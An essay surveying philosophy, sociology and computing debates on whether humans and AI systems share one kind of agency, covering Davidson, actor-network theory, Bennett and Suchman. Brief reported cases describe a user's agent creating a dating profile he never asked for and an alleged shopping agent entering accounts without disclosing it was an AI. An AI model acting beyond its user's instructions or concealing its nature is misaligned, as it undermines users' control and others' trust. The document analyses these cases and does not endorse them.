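# Whether humans and machines should share one definition of moral and political agency

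## What it means to share one kind of agency

Agency is the capacity to act, which is more than being moved by something else or having effects on other things. Adult humans have it. Philosophers, sociologists and computer scientists disagree over whether tools and intelligent machines also have it and, if so, whether in the same sense as people. Some writers defend a shared definition, under which humans and at least some machines are agents in the same sense. Others reply that any such definition is false, or that adopting it does moral and political damage. The disagreement is older than today's AI, but it has become harder to avoid now that companies sell software "agents" that log in to websites and spend their customers' money.

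In a lawsuit that reached a US appeals court in 2026, for example, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an "Assistant" that can shop for its user. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts and bought products at their direction, without disclosing that it was an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms of service. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute. The Assistant was not a defendant, and the judges had to decide whether the customer or Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

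In March the district court sided with Amazon. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* explains that the court treated Perplexity as a separate visitor, like a friend the customer sends to the shop, and so required it to have Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. In August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals disagreed. It held that the customer is the one accessing Amazon, "with the help of the Assistant", largely because the software ran on the customer's own machine. It left open whether a provider with more control over its agent might count as the one accessing Amazon. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity failed in September, so the August ruling stayed in place.

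At the appeal hearing, one of the judges asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a Reuters story carried by Stockopedia. The court found that it could decide the case without answering. It wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position, quoted that line with approval. The ruling settles the question only for one statute, so the philosophical question remains largely open.

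In the Amazon case, a human at least wanted the purchase. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026) describes a stranger case. Jack Luo, a computer science student in California, told his AI agent to join Moltbook, a social network for such agents, and other platforms. The agent then created a dating profile for him and screened potential matches, which he had not asked for or expected. It is natural to say that the agent signed him up, but in what sense did it act?

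### The standard account of action

People use "act" very loosely. The earliest known use of "agent" in English, in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, meant "a force capable of acting on matter", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*. In that sense, acid is an agent, and so is anything else that has effects. The encyclopedia's *Action* entry makes finer distinctions. A fire is active when it burns a passive log, but ants building a nest act in a sense that the fire does not. A person who makes a phone call or protests an injustice acts in a further sense, because they do so intentionally.

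Two works from the middle of the twentieth century shaped how most philosophers think about intentional action. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which an answer gives the person's reason for acting. A woman who is asked why she is pumping water may say "to fill the tank". If she is asked why she is casting a shadow on the wall, she may say she hadn't noticed that she was. In that case the question does not apply, and she did not cast the shadow intentionally.

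Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that such a reason consists of a desire for some end and a belief that the action will bring it about. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson also argued that this pair causes the action. Suppose Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it, but goes only for the haircut. Either pair would make sense of the trip, but Davidson argued that the haircut is Larry's actual reason because only that desire and belief caused him to go.

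The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry distinguishes a *standard conception* of agency from a *standard theory*. On the standard conception, an agent is a being that can act intentionally. The standard theory adds Davidson's requirement that the right mental states cause the movement in the right way. Davidson illustrated the need for "in the right way" with a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His desire and belief have caused his grip to loosen, but he has not let go on purpose, and arguably has not acted at all. Philosophers still disagree about how to define "the right way".

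On this account, a single event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Someone flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something the person did, because the same event was intentional under the description "flipping the switch". A customer who tells the Assistant to buy soap, and has never read Amazon's terms, might unintentionally breach them in the same way, by intentionally doing something else. For the Assistant to have breached them, it would have to have been doing something, under some description, for a reason of its own. If it wasn't, the breach was something the customer or Perplexity did, or something that merely happened. Luo's profile is harder to classify because the only intentional human act, telling the agent to join some platforms, is so far removed from the result.

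### What computer scientists mean by an agent

Computer science requires much less of an agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives the classical definition of an agent as an entity that perceives and acts within an environment. Perceiving can simply mean taking in a signal, and acting can mean producing any output that changes something. The most basic are simple reflex agents, which apply fixed rules of the form "if this condition, then that action" to whatever they currently detect. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) points out that some approaches in AI extend the notion to thermostats, which register the temperature and switch the heating on or off. Anscombe's "Why?" applies to a thermostat only as a question about its wiring or the people who installed it.

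Other technical definitions are stricter. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) describes a formal vocabulary from 1993 in which the properties of agents include succeeding at a specified task, having the means to carry it out, and being able to distinguish the features of the world that matter to the task. An engineer can check all of these properties without any theory of mind, which is a large part of their appeal.

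The technology has since changed far more than the definition. Systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, can work out what to do from goals, observations and memory even when no programmer has supplied a complete model of the task. The computing sense of "agent" covers both these systems and something as simple as a thermostat, so the fact that engineers call the Assistant an agent is no evidence that it has reasons. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes much of the term's usage in computing and information systems research as loose and often metaphorical.

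Today's systems may, however, meet more than the weak standard. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target state or as rankings of possible states. On those definitions, many AI systems have both, and so are agents in something close to Davidson's sense. A critic can answer that talk of a machine's beliefs is only a useful heuristic. The paper replies that such usefulness is good evidence that the beliefs are real, especially if we could not explain the system without attributing beliefs to it. Whether that reply works depends on what a belief is, as does much of the later argument about machines.

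### One word, three ways of applying

Humans and machines could both be called agents without sharing one definition of agency. Aristotle distinguished several ways in which one word can apply to different things, and his distinctions fit this dispute well.

A word is *univocal* when it applies to everything it names in the same sense. "Animal" is univocal when applied to humans and oxen, because the same account of what an animal is fits both. At the other extreme, a word can have unrelated senses, as "bank" does when it refers to the side of a river and to a financial institution.

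Aristotle's example of something in between, from the fourth book of the *Metaphysics*, is "healthy". A body is healthy in the central sense. Food is healthy because it keeps a body healthy, and a complexion is healthy because it is a sign of a healthy body. These are different senses, but they share a word because the other two depend on the first. We have to mention healthy bodies to explain what makes food healthy, but we can explain what a healthy body is without mentioning food.

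"Agent" could work in any of these ways when people apply it to machines:

| How "agent" applies | What it means to call the Assistant an agent |
|---|---|
| In one sense (univocal) | It meets the same definition that its user meets |
| In unrelated senses | It fits a technical term that happens to share a spelling with the philosophers' word |
| In a derived sense | It counts as an agent only through the purposes of the people who make or use it |

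Only the first row is a shared definition. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of software agents, leans towards the second row when it follows the scholar Mussgnug in treating one use of "agent" as "a technical term encountered throughout current public discourse", without any claim about moral agency. If that were the only use, there would be nothing to argue about, just as a geographer and a banker don't disagree when they use "bank" to mean different things.

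The history of the word "agentic" suggests, however, that its use for both people and machines is not pure coincidence. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) traces the word to the psychologist Albert Bandura, who used it in 1986 for people's capacity to direct and regulate their own conduct, and who did not have machines in mind. Writers on AI adopted it in the 2020s, presumably because the systems seemed similar in relevant ways. This kind of borrowing shows that the two senses are connected, but not that they are the same. The computer mouse, for example, was named after the animal, but the two meanings of "mouse" are different.

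Defenders of a shared definition can fairly point out that a word can apply to two things in the same sense but to different degrees. A suitcase and a lorry can both be heavy in the same sense, though the lorry weighs far more. Likewise, a definition could make humans and machines agents in the same sense while allowing that humans have vastly more of whatever makes something an agent.

### Three claims that need separate arguments

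Someone who accepts a univocal definition has accepted less than it may seem. Arguments about machine agency often run together three claims:

- **The broad claim:** humans and at least some machines belong to one class of agents.
- **The moral claim:** membership of that class is enough for moral agency, the capacity to act in ways for which one can rightly be praised, blamed or held to duties.
- **The political claim:** membership of that class is enough for political agency, the capacity to take part in making collective decisions and to answer for them to others.

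Something can be an agent in the broad sense without being a moral agent. A cat that stalks a bird is an agent on many accounts, but nobody thinks it has done wrong. Political agency seems to require still more. A being might be able to keep or break a promise, and deserve blame for breaking it, yet be unable to argue a case to other people or explain its vote to them afterwards. It would have moral agency without political agency.

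The claims are easy to confuse. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a Montreal symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, observes that philosophy typically understands agents as "members of moral and political communities", while AI research often describes agents without assuming any robust moral responsibility. A reader who understands "agent" in the philosophers' sense when reading an engineering paper will take the broad claim to include the other two.

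Anyone who defends all three claims also faces a trade-off in defining "agent". Under an undemanding definition, machines qualify easily, but so do thermostats, and the claim that every agent is a moral agent becomes absurd. A more demanding definition could make that claim plausible, for instance by requiring agents to reflect on their own reasons and revise them, but then it is no longer obvious that any machine qualifies. Groups such as corporations raise the same difficulty, since many people accept that a company acts but doubt that it can be guilty of anything. Legal personhood is a separate matter, since a legislature can grant or withhold that status without settling any of the three claims.

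### Agents, patients and causes

An agent can act, while a moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not it can act morally. (In an older, wider sense, a "patient" is anything acted on, such as a log in a fire, but that sense doesn't imply moral concern.) Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* distinguishes deserving moral concern from being capable of moral action. A newborn baby, for example, is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Whether a machine is a moral agent and whether it is a moral patient therefore require separate evidence. If some future system could suffer, that would be a reason to treat it well, but it would not show that anyone could rightly blame it. Likewise, a machine that met every condition for blame would not necessarily be able to suffer.

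Causing an outcome also differs from being responsible for it. Tollon discusses a comparison from the philosopher Deborah Johnson and her co-authors, in which a traffic light and a traffic officer perform the same function at a junction. Both affect who gets through safely, but only the officer can be at fault. Similarly, drivers do not owe gratitude to automatic emergency braking, even though it prevents crashes.

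In Luo's case, the software plainly caused the dating profile to exist. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the reporters that when such a tool misbehaves, the open question is, in effect, "was it not well designed", or did the user tell it to? Either answer would make a human responsible. Adding the agent itself to the list of those who might be responsible requires the moral claim as well as the causal facts.

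### Attacking a definition as false and as harmful

Critics of a shared definition make two complaints, that it is false and that it has bad effects. At the Montreal symposium, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents, have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and so are not agents in any meaningful sense. If Hattiangadi is right, a definition that counts them as agents in the same sense as people is false. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, another speaker, also doubted that they are agents in that sense, and worried that calling them agents may confuse people about responsibility, trust and moral standing. Lucy Suchman also objects to the effect of a common definition on how we see the differences between people and machines.

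*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) makes both complaints. It argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and therefore have no real agency, and that describing them as independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and deploy them. Only the first complaint bears on whether the systems are agents, because a description can be true or false whether or not it diverts attention.

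The complaints also call for different evidence. A critic who says a definition is false needs an account of what agency is and facts about how the machines work, while a critic who says it is harmful needs facts about people, such as whether juries, customers or officials who think of a machine as an agent blame its makers less. A computer scientist can avoid the charge of falsehood by saying that "agent" is a stipulation, adopted for convenience and neither true nor false. That reply doesn't answer the charge of harm, which grows stronger as the term spreads beyond the laboratory where everyone knew what it meant.

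## Agency as an effect of networks of people and things

Actor-network theory applies one unusually broad definition of agency to people and things. A person, a gun, a speed bump and a bed of scallops can all count as actors, and none of them needs to have a mind. Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law began developing the theory in the early 1980s from studies of how scientists and engineers work. Law later described it as a "disparate family" of tools and methods, according to *What has become of critique*, and Latour rejected the name in 1999 before accepting it again in 2005. In this theory, a "network" is any set of connections between people and things through which something gets done.

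Callon's (1986) *Some elements of a sociology of translation* applies this approach to a fishery in Brittany. The scallops in St Brieuc Bay were declining, and three researchers hoped to restore them with a Japanese technique in which larvae anchor themselves to collectors in the water. The plan depended on the larvae anchoring and on the fishermen leaving the young scallops alone. Callon described both groups in the same vocabulary, writing that the researchers had to "negotiate" with the larvae as well as the fishermen. Eventually the larvae stopped anchoring, and fishermen dredged the protected beds. Callon called his commitment to explaining conflicting viewpoints in the same terms *generalised symmetry*. He also refused to divide the world in advance into a natural part and a social part.

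### Actants, and a man with a gun

In the theory, anything that acts is an *actant*. Latour took the term from the narrative theorist A. J. Greimas, for whom either a magic sword or a loyal squire can fill the role of the hero's helper. *On actor-network theory* (Latour, 1997) defines an actant as "something that acts or to which activity is granted by others". Anything can be an actant if someone grants that it is the source of an action. An actant needs no beliefs or desires, so Davidson's account of acting for a reason has no bearing on who or what qualifies.

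A thing can meet one half of that definition without meeting the other. Acid dissolves metal even if no one grants it activity, and believers may grant activity to a relic that does nothing. An earlier version, which Rose and Truex quote in *Machine Agency as Perceived Autonomy*, is closer to the second half. It defines an actant as whoever or whatever a spokesperson represents, so a union leader's members and a biologist's microbes both count. Under this version, it matters who grants the activity, a question that Lucy Suchman presses.

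Latour (1999), in *Pandora's Hope*, explains the idea through the American argument over gun control. Campaigners say that guns kill people. The National Rifle Association (NRA) replies that people kill people, treating the gun as a neutral tool for carrying out what its owner already intended. Latour thinks both sides are wrong to assume that the person and the gun each have a fixed character before the person picks up the gun.

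In Latour's example, an angry man wants revenge, but something stops him, perhaps that he isn't strong enough, so he turns to a gun. The man and the gun now form a third, composite agent. This agent may return to the man's original goal, in which case the NRA is right, or it may drift towards the gun's purpose, as gun-control campaigners fear. Latour thinks it more common for a new goal to appear that belonged to neither. The man wanted only to injure, but with a gun in his hand he wants to kill. Latour calls this shift *translation*. It also changes the gun, from an object in a drawer to a weapon aimed at someone.

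Latour gives no figures on how often this happens, and only psychologists or criminologists could supply them. Still, a single real case would be enough to show that tools are not always neutral. Latour then concludes that "Responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants." This follows from the story if "responsibility" means contributing to the outcome, but not if it means being open to blame.

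Latour then extends the point from goals to actions. He writes that when a chimpanzee sharpens a stick and uses it to get a banana, the chimp plus the stick "reach" the banana, with a plural verb. In his view, it is the US Air Force that flies, not its B-52s, because flying takes runways and crews as well as planes. By the same reasoning, the customer, the Assistant and a good deal of other equipment together made the purchases in the Amazon case. The appeals court instead treated the customer as the actor and the Assistant as an aid, which is the division Latour wants to avoid making in advance.

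### Handing a task to concrete

Things also take over tasks from people, which Latour calls *delegation*. Suppose that drivers go too fast across a university campus. The university could put up a sign asking them to slow down so as not to endanger students. Instead, its engineers install a speed bump, and drivers slow down to protect their suspension. Their motive is now self-interest rather than conscience, but the cars slow down in either case. The bump works day and night without an engineer or police officer present, so what the engineers did years ago still affects today's drivers.

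In an essay on everyday devices, Latour compares a driver who fastens his seat belt out of habit with one whose car will not start until he does. A police officer looking on would see no difference, and Latour asks whether the morality lies in the car's wiring or in the driver's nerves. (New cars in the United States were briefly required to have such an interlock, as Brey notes in *Artifacts as Social Agents* (2005).) But the drivers differ in a way the officer can't see, because the one with the habit would also buckle up in an old car with no interlock, and the other might not.

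Latour argues that nonhumans to which people delegate tasks "also act, displace goals, and contribute to their definition". A speed bump slows cars because somebody wanted slow cars, so its agency may seem to come from that person, as Latour's opponents would say. But the bump also replaced an appeal to the driver's conscience with a threat to the car's springs, and it slows ambulances, which nobody wanted.

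Rose and Truex suggest why both sides can seem right. They discuss an office application, built on Lotus Notes, that some users found unacceptably slow. If we study the office at one moment, the slowness looks like a property of the machine, with its own effects on users. If we follow the application's development over time, we see that the slowness results from many human decisions about hardware, programming and network layout. They conclude that machine agency is *perceived autonomy*, meaning that the machine seems to act by itself when we look at its use and leave out its development. This account works well for a slow database but less well for the dating profile that Jack Luo's agent made, because someone who traced the profile back might find no human decision to make one.

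### Three readings of symmetry

Under the rule of symmetry, as Brey states it, analysts should give people, natural things and devices similar roles in their explanations and describe them all in one vocabulary. A mechanical door closer and a porter who shuts the door then have the same kind of link to the door. A traffic light and a traffic officer have the same kind of link to the drivers who obey them. Johnson and her co-authors pointed out that only the officer can be at fault. A symmetrical description leaves this difference out, and critics and defenders disagree over whether omitting it amounts to denying it.

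The question is difficult partly because "symmetry" can mean several things. At a conference in October 1997, Suchman argued against defining agency so that humans and machines have the same kind. Jay Lemke, an American education researcher who heard the debate, distinguished three meanings of "symmetry" in *Tucson reports* (1997), a message to a mailing list.

Latour's writings give little support to the reading that things have the kind of agency we ordinarily ascribe to people, and Lemke called that reading a misinterpretation. Latour mentions "the gun's will" only when describing a view he considers a myth, that technology has a destiny no human can master. He also writes that nonhumans can have goals, and immediately adds that engineers prefer to call them functions.

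Another reading reduces the notion of human agency until it also applies to things. Lemke thought this possibility worried Suchman most, and she had some reason to worry. Latour writes that "There is no model of (human) actor in ANT" (actor-network theory), and accepts that critics could fairly object to its complete indifference to human competence. He replies that this thin vocabulary is a tool for recording what the observer sees. Calling people actants, he argues, no more describes what people are like than the rules of map-making describe the shape of a particular coast.

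Lemke instead took Latour to mean that neither humans nor nonhumans have agency on their own, and that all agency exists in and through networks that include both. This relational reading has the best support. In *Pandora's Hope*, Latour says that action is a property of "an association of actants", and that his inquiry may arrive at full human subjects but cannot start from them. In *On recalling ANT*, Latour (1999) goes further and argues that people get their intentions, subjectivity and even morality from what circulates through networks, and that they "subscribe" to these things much as they subscribe to cable television.

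The same essay describes actor-network theory as "a method and not a theory". A method, like a stipulated definition, cannot be false, but Latour cannot consistently rely on that defence. *On actor-network theory* lists three strands of the approach, one of which is a claim about what actants themselves are like, and says that the approach works only when all three are fused.

Taken as a claim about the world, the relational reading gives a single definition of agency, since people and guns have it on the same terms. The main argument for it is that people can hardly do anything without things. That is true, but it doesn't show that things have agency in the same way, just as a fish's need for water doesn't show that the water swims. Latour considers a similar objection, that women make computer chips but no computer has ever made a woman. He replies that common sense is an unreliable guide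 here, and that the maker's action is also made up of many nested practices and devices. This shows that she depends on things, but not that they depend on her in the same way. Latour even allows us to call one participant the prime mover if we still count the others, which most of his critics could accept.

Lemke noticed that his reading had "potentially radical implications" for moral and legal accountability, and asked his colleagues what they thought. The political theorist Jane Bennett later examined such implications in the case of a real disaster.

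### The blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure left about fifty million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario without electricity. In *Vibrant Matter* (2010), Bennett describes the power grid as an *assemblage*, a grouping of very different things that work together with nothing in overall charge. It includes wires, trees, computer programs, power companies, consumers, the electricity itself, and the legislation that had opened the market to competition. That day, some generators shut down and the current moved to other lines. Several of those lines failed after touching trees, and the extra load brought down many more. At one point power surged around Lake Erie in a direction the operators had not expected.

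Bennett breaks agency down into several elements, none of which requires a mind, and she doesn't suggest that the electricity meant to do this. One element is *efficacy*, the power to make something new happen. Another is *trajectory*, a tendency to move in some direction, even if nobody chose the destination. A third is a kind of causation in which effects feed back into their causes, so that no single event sets off all the rest. *Accidental Agents* (Crowley, 2022) quotes her as saying that efficacy is spread over the whole field "rather than being a capacity localized in a human body". Human intentions still matter on her account, but they achieve something only together with tools, minerals, microbes and the like.

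A joint US-Canadian inquiry put much of the blame for the 2003 blackout on FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. It had let trees grow too close to its lines, and its control-room alarms had failed without the operators realising. Bennett writes that she would enjoy blaming deregulation and corporate greed, but cannot honestly say that they were the real culprits. She thinks reformers can usefully put pressure on companies, but that no member of an assemblage can bear full responsibility for what the whole does. In her view, individuals have a more modest responsibility, which includes asking whether to withdraw from assemblages that are likely to do harm.

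Bennett knows that this weakens the case against particular people, but she accepts it for two reasons. She thinks the strong kind of individual responsibility doesn't exist, so it is unjust to hold people to it. She also thinks a politics centred on condemning culprits does little good, because it draws attention away from the many other sources of a harm. She concedes that it is a matter of political judgement whether we now need to attend to those other sources more than we need to hold specific humans to account.

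The choice may be less stark than Bennett suggests. The inquiry traced the roles of software, trees and power flows in detail, and it still identified FirstEnergy as the company responsible for trimming the trees. FirstEnergy did not control the whole grid, but it was still at fault for neglecting its own part. Bennett's argument is a reason not to hold one party responsible for everything that happened, but it doesn't undermine the more ordinary judgement that a company failed in a duty it could have met.

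### Whose word to take about the scallops

Some of the sharpest early criticism came from fellow sociologists of science. In *Epistemological chicken*, Collins and Yearley (1992) criticized Callon's study of scallops and an essay by Latour on door closers. They argued that anyone who gives things a role in explaining science faces a dilemma, which Pickering (1993) sets out in *The Mangle of Practice*. Suppose a sociologist writes that the scallop larvae refused to anchor. If she treats this as something the researchers reported, it is a human product and she can study it as one. If she treats it as a fact about larvae, she can only take the word of the marine biologists, who have the instruments and training to establish such facts. Either way, she has nothing of her own to say about what the larvae did. Collins and Yearley concluded that sociologists should attribute agency only to humans.

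Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, answered that their programme was the only way out of this predicament. As Pickering understands the reply, they rejected the choice between scientists' facts and sociologists' accounts and turned to how texts work. In a text, an actant can begin as a real thing, turn out to be a social construct, and become real again, and an analyst can follow these changes without ruling on them. Pickering finds this ingenious but thinks it concedes too much, because talk of material agency was attractive for directing attention to what machines and substances do, and the reply goes back to what people write about them.

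He suggests a different solution. Nobody knows in advance what a new machine or material will do, and scientists find out by trying things, failing and adjusting. Until they do, they can't predict the outcome any better than a sociologist can. A sociologist can therefore record that the material resisted and what the researchers did next, without relying on an explanation the researchers reached only afterwards. Things still have a role in this account, but a weaker one than symmetry gives them, because a material can resist a plan without having a plan of its own.

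### Intentions and purposes

Pickering accepts that weaker role because he thinks people and things are not symmetrical when it comes to intention. He says he cannot understand scientific practice without understanding scientists' intentions, but he does not need to understand the intentions of things. In his view, people set themselves future goals and work towards them, while quarks, microbes and machine tools do not.

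Latour would answer that intentions also come from networks. No one could intend to win a Nobel Prize without laboratories, journals and a prize committee. But an intention can come from a network and still belong to one person, just as children learn to speak from other people and what they then say is still their own. Rose and Truex identify another difficulty for those who disagree with Latour here. Actor-network theorists say that actants "enrol" allies and "delegate" tasks, and these verbs seem to require intentions. An analyst who attributes intentions only to humans therefore cannot safely use much of the theory's vocabulary to describe things.

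Activity theory, which grew out of Soviet psychology, makes purpose central. Its unit of study is an activity that people carry out for some motive, using tools and signs that mediate between them and what they are working on. Its supporters share Latour's interest in equipment but reject his symmetrical treatment of people and things. Reijo Miettinen (1999) and Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, in *Acting with Technology* (2006), argue that activity starts from people's needs and purposes, and that a tool at most carries out purposes that came from someone else.

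In an exchange preserved in *mediation, symmetry, and ANT* (Lemke, 2002), Ana Marjanovic-Shane argued that a pot's relation to the person holding it is simply causal, while the person's relation to the pot is mediated by culture, history and concern for others. An object falls whenever nothing holds it up, whatever the consequences, but a person holding a scalding pot of soup may keep hold of it and get burned because dropping it might hurt someone else. Lemke replied that mediation is everywhere in actor-network theory and runs both ways, since people are also the means by which one tool leads to the making of another. He also argued that Latour's networks are not deterministic, because meanings affect what happens throughout them.

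Lemke's reply shows that people can mediate between things, as things do between people, but it doesn't explain what in the pot corresponds to deciding to hold on. However, Marjanovic-Shane's example is strong because a pot is so simple. A shopping program can be built to accept one bad result to avoid a worse one, and its behaviour would then look more like the person's than the pot's. To still count such a program as a tool, an activity theorist has to rely on the claim that its purposes belong to somebody else.

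### Does giving things agency hide the powerful?

Alf Hornborg and Andreas Malm, who both write about the ecological crisis, object on political as well as philosophical grounds to attributing agency to things. Crowley sets out their case before disputing it. Hornborg says that theorists such as Latour and Bennett confuse "purposive agency and merely having consequences". In his view, objects can prompt or constrain what living things do, but only living things act. Malm restricts agency further, to beings with minds. He argues that a meteorite's effect on what it hits makes it a cause rather than an agent.

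Hornborg argues that without this distinction we cannot expose the exploitative power relations behind economic growth and technological progress. Malm adds that only deliberate human resistance could slow the climate emergency, so a theory that plays down the most distinctively human forms of agency undermines the people who need to exercise them.

Crowley thinks these accusations are mostly unfair. Crowley reads Bennett and the political theorist William Connolly as advising humans on how to act with a better understanding of their surroundings, and thinks neither treats people and things as politically equal. Bennett says she sets aside what is distinctive about humans only "for a while and up to a point". Connolly credits simple natural processes with "minimal agency" but keeps "complex agency" for humans. He also calls for general strikes across whole regions, and Crowley concedes that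 the strikers would all be human.

This defence works, but it makes the shared definition less useful. Connolly can still say that humans and natural processes are agents in the same sense but to different degrees, as a suitcase and a lorry are both heavy. But all the political action he recommends depends on the complex agency that only humans have, and Hornborg and Malm could accept nearly everything he says about strikes.

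Experiments on blame could help settle whether describing things as agents hides the role of powerful people. Latour, who later proposed ways of representing nonhumans in politics, has a good reply on another point, which is that power lasts because of things. A dominant baboon relies almost entirely on its social skills and has to keep re-establishing its position, whereas human rulers have walls, locks and files that keep working while they sleep. Anyone studying how a company keeps control of its customers should therefore look closely at its passwords and servers. Hornborg and Malm could accept that, as long as the researcher also identifies who chose the passwords and who could change them.

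## Lucy Suchman's argument against a common definition

The complaint that a shared definition of agency is harmful goes back at least to a talk that Lucy Suchman gave in October 1997 at the annual meeting of the Society for Social Studies of Science in Tucson, Arizona. Suchman, an anthropologist, spent twenty years at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). The best-known wording of her argument comes from an audience member, Lemke, who reported her in a message to a mailing list as arguing that it is "morally and politically unwise" to define agency so that humans and machines have the same kind.

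Lemke was more tentative in attributing a second claim to Suchman, writing that she "seems" to hold that artefacts have agency only as part of networks that include people, and that their agency derives from human agency. This claim is about what is true, whereas "unwise" is a judgement about what we should do. Three days later Mike Cole (1997), in *Re: Tucson reports*, quoted Lemke's paragraph and said it resonated with him "strongly, positively". Cole was relying on Lemke's summary, so his message is not independent evidence of what Suchman said.

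Her own essay on the subject, *Human/Machine Reconsidered* (Suchman, 1998), is more guarded than the word "unwise" suggests. In the abstract, she proposes "a reconsideration of those boundaries" between humans and machines and calls the essay only "the beginnings of the argument". She later revised it, and took up the same themes in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (Suchman, 2007), an expanded edition of her first book. There she takes agency to mean "the capacity for action" and leaves open what that involves. She says she wants to study how people come to see machines as agents, what is at stake when they do, and "why we might want to resist", rather than argue about machine agency from first principles.

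### The photocopier study

Suchman's interest in the question began in the early 1980s, when Xerox was selling a large photocopier with many functions. An advertisement promised that users only had to press the green button, but customers complained that the machine was "too complicated". Suchman, then a doctoral student, persuaded her colleagues to install one at PARC and invite co-workers to try it. These were scientists and engineers, she recounts, and they had trouble with it too. She concluded that the problem was unfamiliarity, and that users would always have to work out what the instructions, however good, meant for the machine in front of them.

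Her colleagues were meanwhile building a prototype help system, a computer attached to the copier that would act as an expert adviser. Suchman (2021) describes the system in *Talk with Machines, Redux*, a 1986 conference paper that she published with a new afterword. The user answered some opening questions about the job, and the program used the answers to identify a goal. Each goal came with a plan, a fixed series of steps. The program then displayed instructions, and the last one on each screen called for an action the machine could detect, such as pressing a button or putting paper in a tray. When the machine detected that action, the next screen appeared. The designers assumed that someone who pressed a given button at a given point must be carrying out the corresponding step.

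Suchman filmed pairs of people who had never used the machine. Because they were working together, they read the instructions aloud, asked each other what the instructions meant, and explained what they thought the machine was doing. She transcribed the tapes in four columns. Two recorded what the users said and did, with one column for what the machine could detect and one for what it could not. The other two recorded what the machine displayed or did, and the designers' reasons for making it respond that way.

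The machine could not detect most of what allowed Suchman to understand the users. It registered only the few actions that changed its state, so it had access to the users, as she put it, "through a pin-hole". If two users misread an instruction, put the wrong page on the glass and pressed Start, a person standing beside them would probably realize from what they said that they were about to make a mistake. The help system would register only that someone had pressed Start at the expected moment, and would move on to the next screen. The users might well take the new screen as a sign that they had got it right.

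People misunderstand each other too, but they are good at catching it. Conversation researchers call this *repair*. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) describes its parts as a source of trouble, a signal that something has gone wrong, and a solution. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which speakers began a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. Suchman argued that users and the copier could not really understand each other while the machine lacked the ability to make repairs. Joseph Weizenbaum noticed a similar limitation in ELIZA, the chatbot he wrote in the 1960s. He designed it largely to conceal its lack of understanding, but an effective conversational partner would need to reveal its misunderstandings.

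This shows that the copier had far less access to the situation than its users did, which Suchman calls an *asymmetry*. It doesn't show that the copier had no agency. A defender of a shared definition could accept the asymmetry and call it a difference of degree.

### What machines can now detect

Machines can now detect much more of what their users do. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that guides people through physical tasks such as making coffee, using audio and video from the user's point of view. A single model tracks the user's progress and separates remarks that need an answer from those that don't, such as a user narrating their own actions. The system therefore has access to most of what Suchman listed as undetectable. It achieved the best overall balance of correctness, timing and speed among the systems tested, though it still sometimes talked over the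 user.

The same work supports Suchman's explanation of why the copier's help system failed. Zhao and colleagues studied recordings of human instructors guiding people through tasks. Instructors needed to speak after only 12.9% of completed steps when users could mostly manage alone, but after 65.9% when users depended on them. The right response to a completed step thus depends on the situation, and a fixed rule of showing the next instruction after each one would often be wrong.

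Noticing mistakes has proved harder. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models, including versions of Google's Gemini, on videos of people cooking, exercising and handling objects. The models were given the last minute of video and the conversation so far, and had to decide whether to speak. They were reasonably good at telling people what to do next but much worse at spotting and correcting errors, which was also the copier's weakness. The test may be a little unfair, because a language model wrote the reference dialogues, and Zhao and colleagues warn that scoring against fixed dialogues can penalise other reasonable responses. But that would not explain why the models missed mistakes altogether.

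Machines also remain weak at repair in conversation. *Mm, Wat?* (2025) describes the repair abilities of conversational agents as "limited and incomplete", and *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* reports that language models behave unreliably when a repair takes several turns. People are part of the problem too. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* describes a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people talked with a program, either on a screen or through a person who spoke the program's words. They began repairs less often on the screen, and even less often when they knew that a program had produced the words. If people don't try to correct a machine, misunderstandings will persist however good it is at repair.

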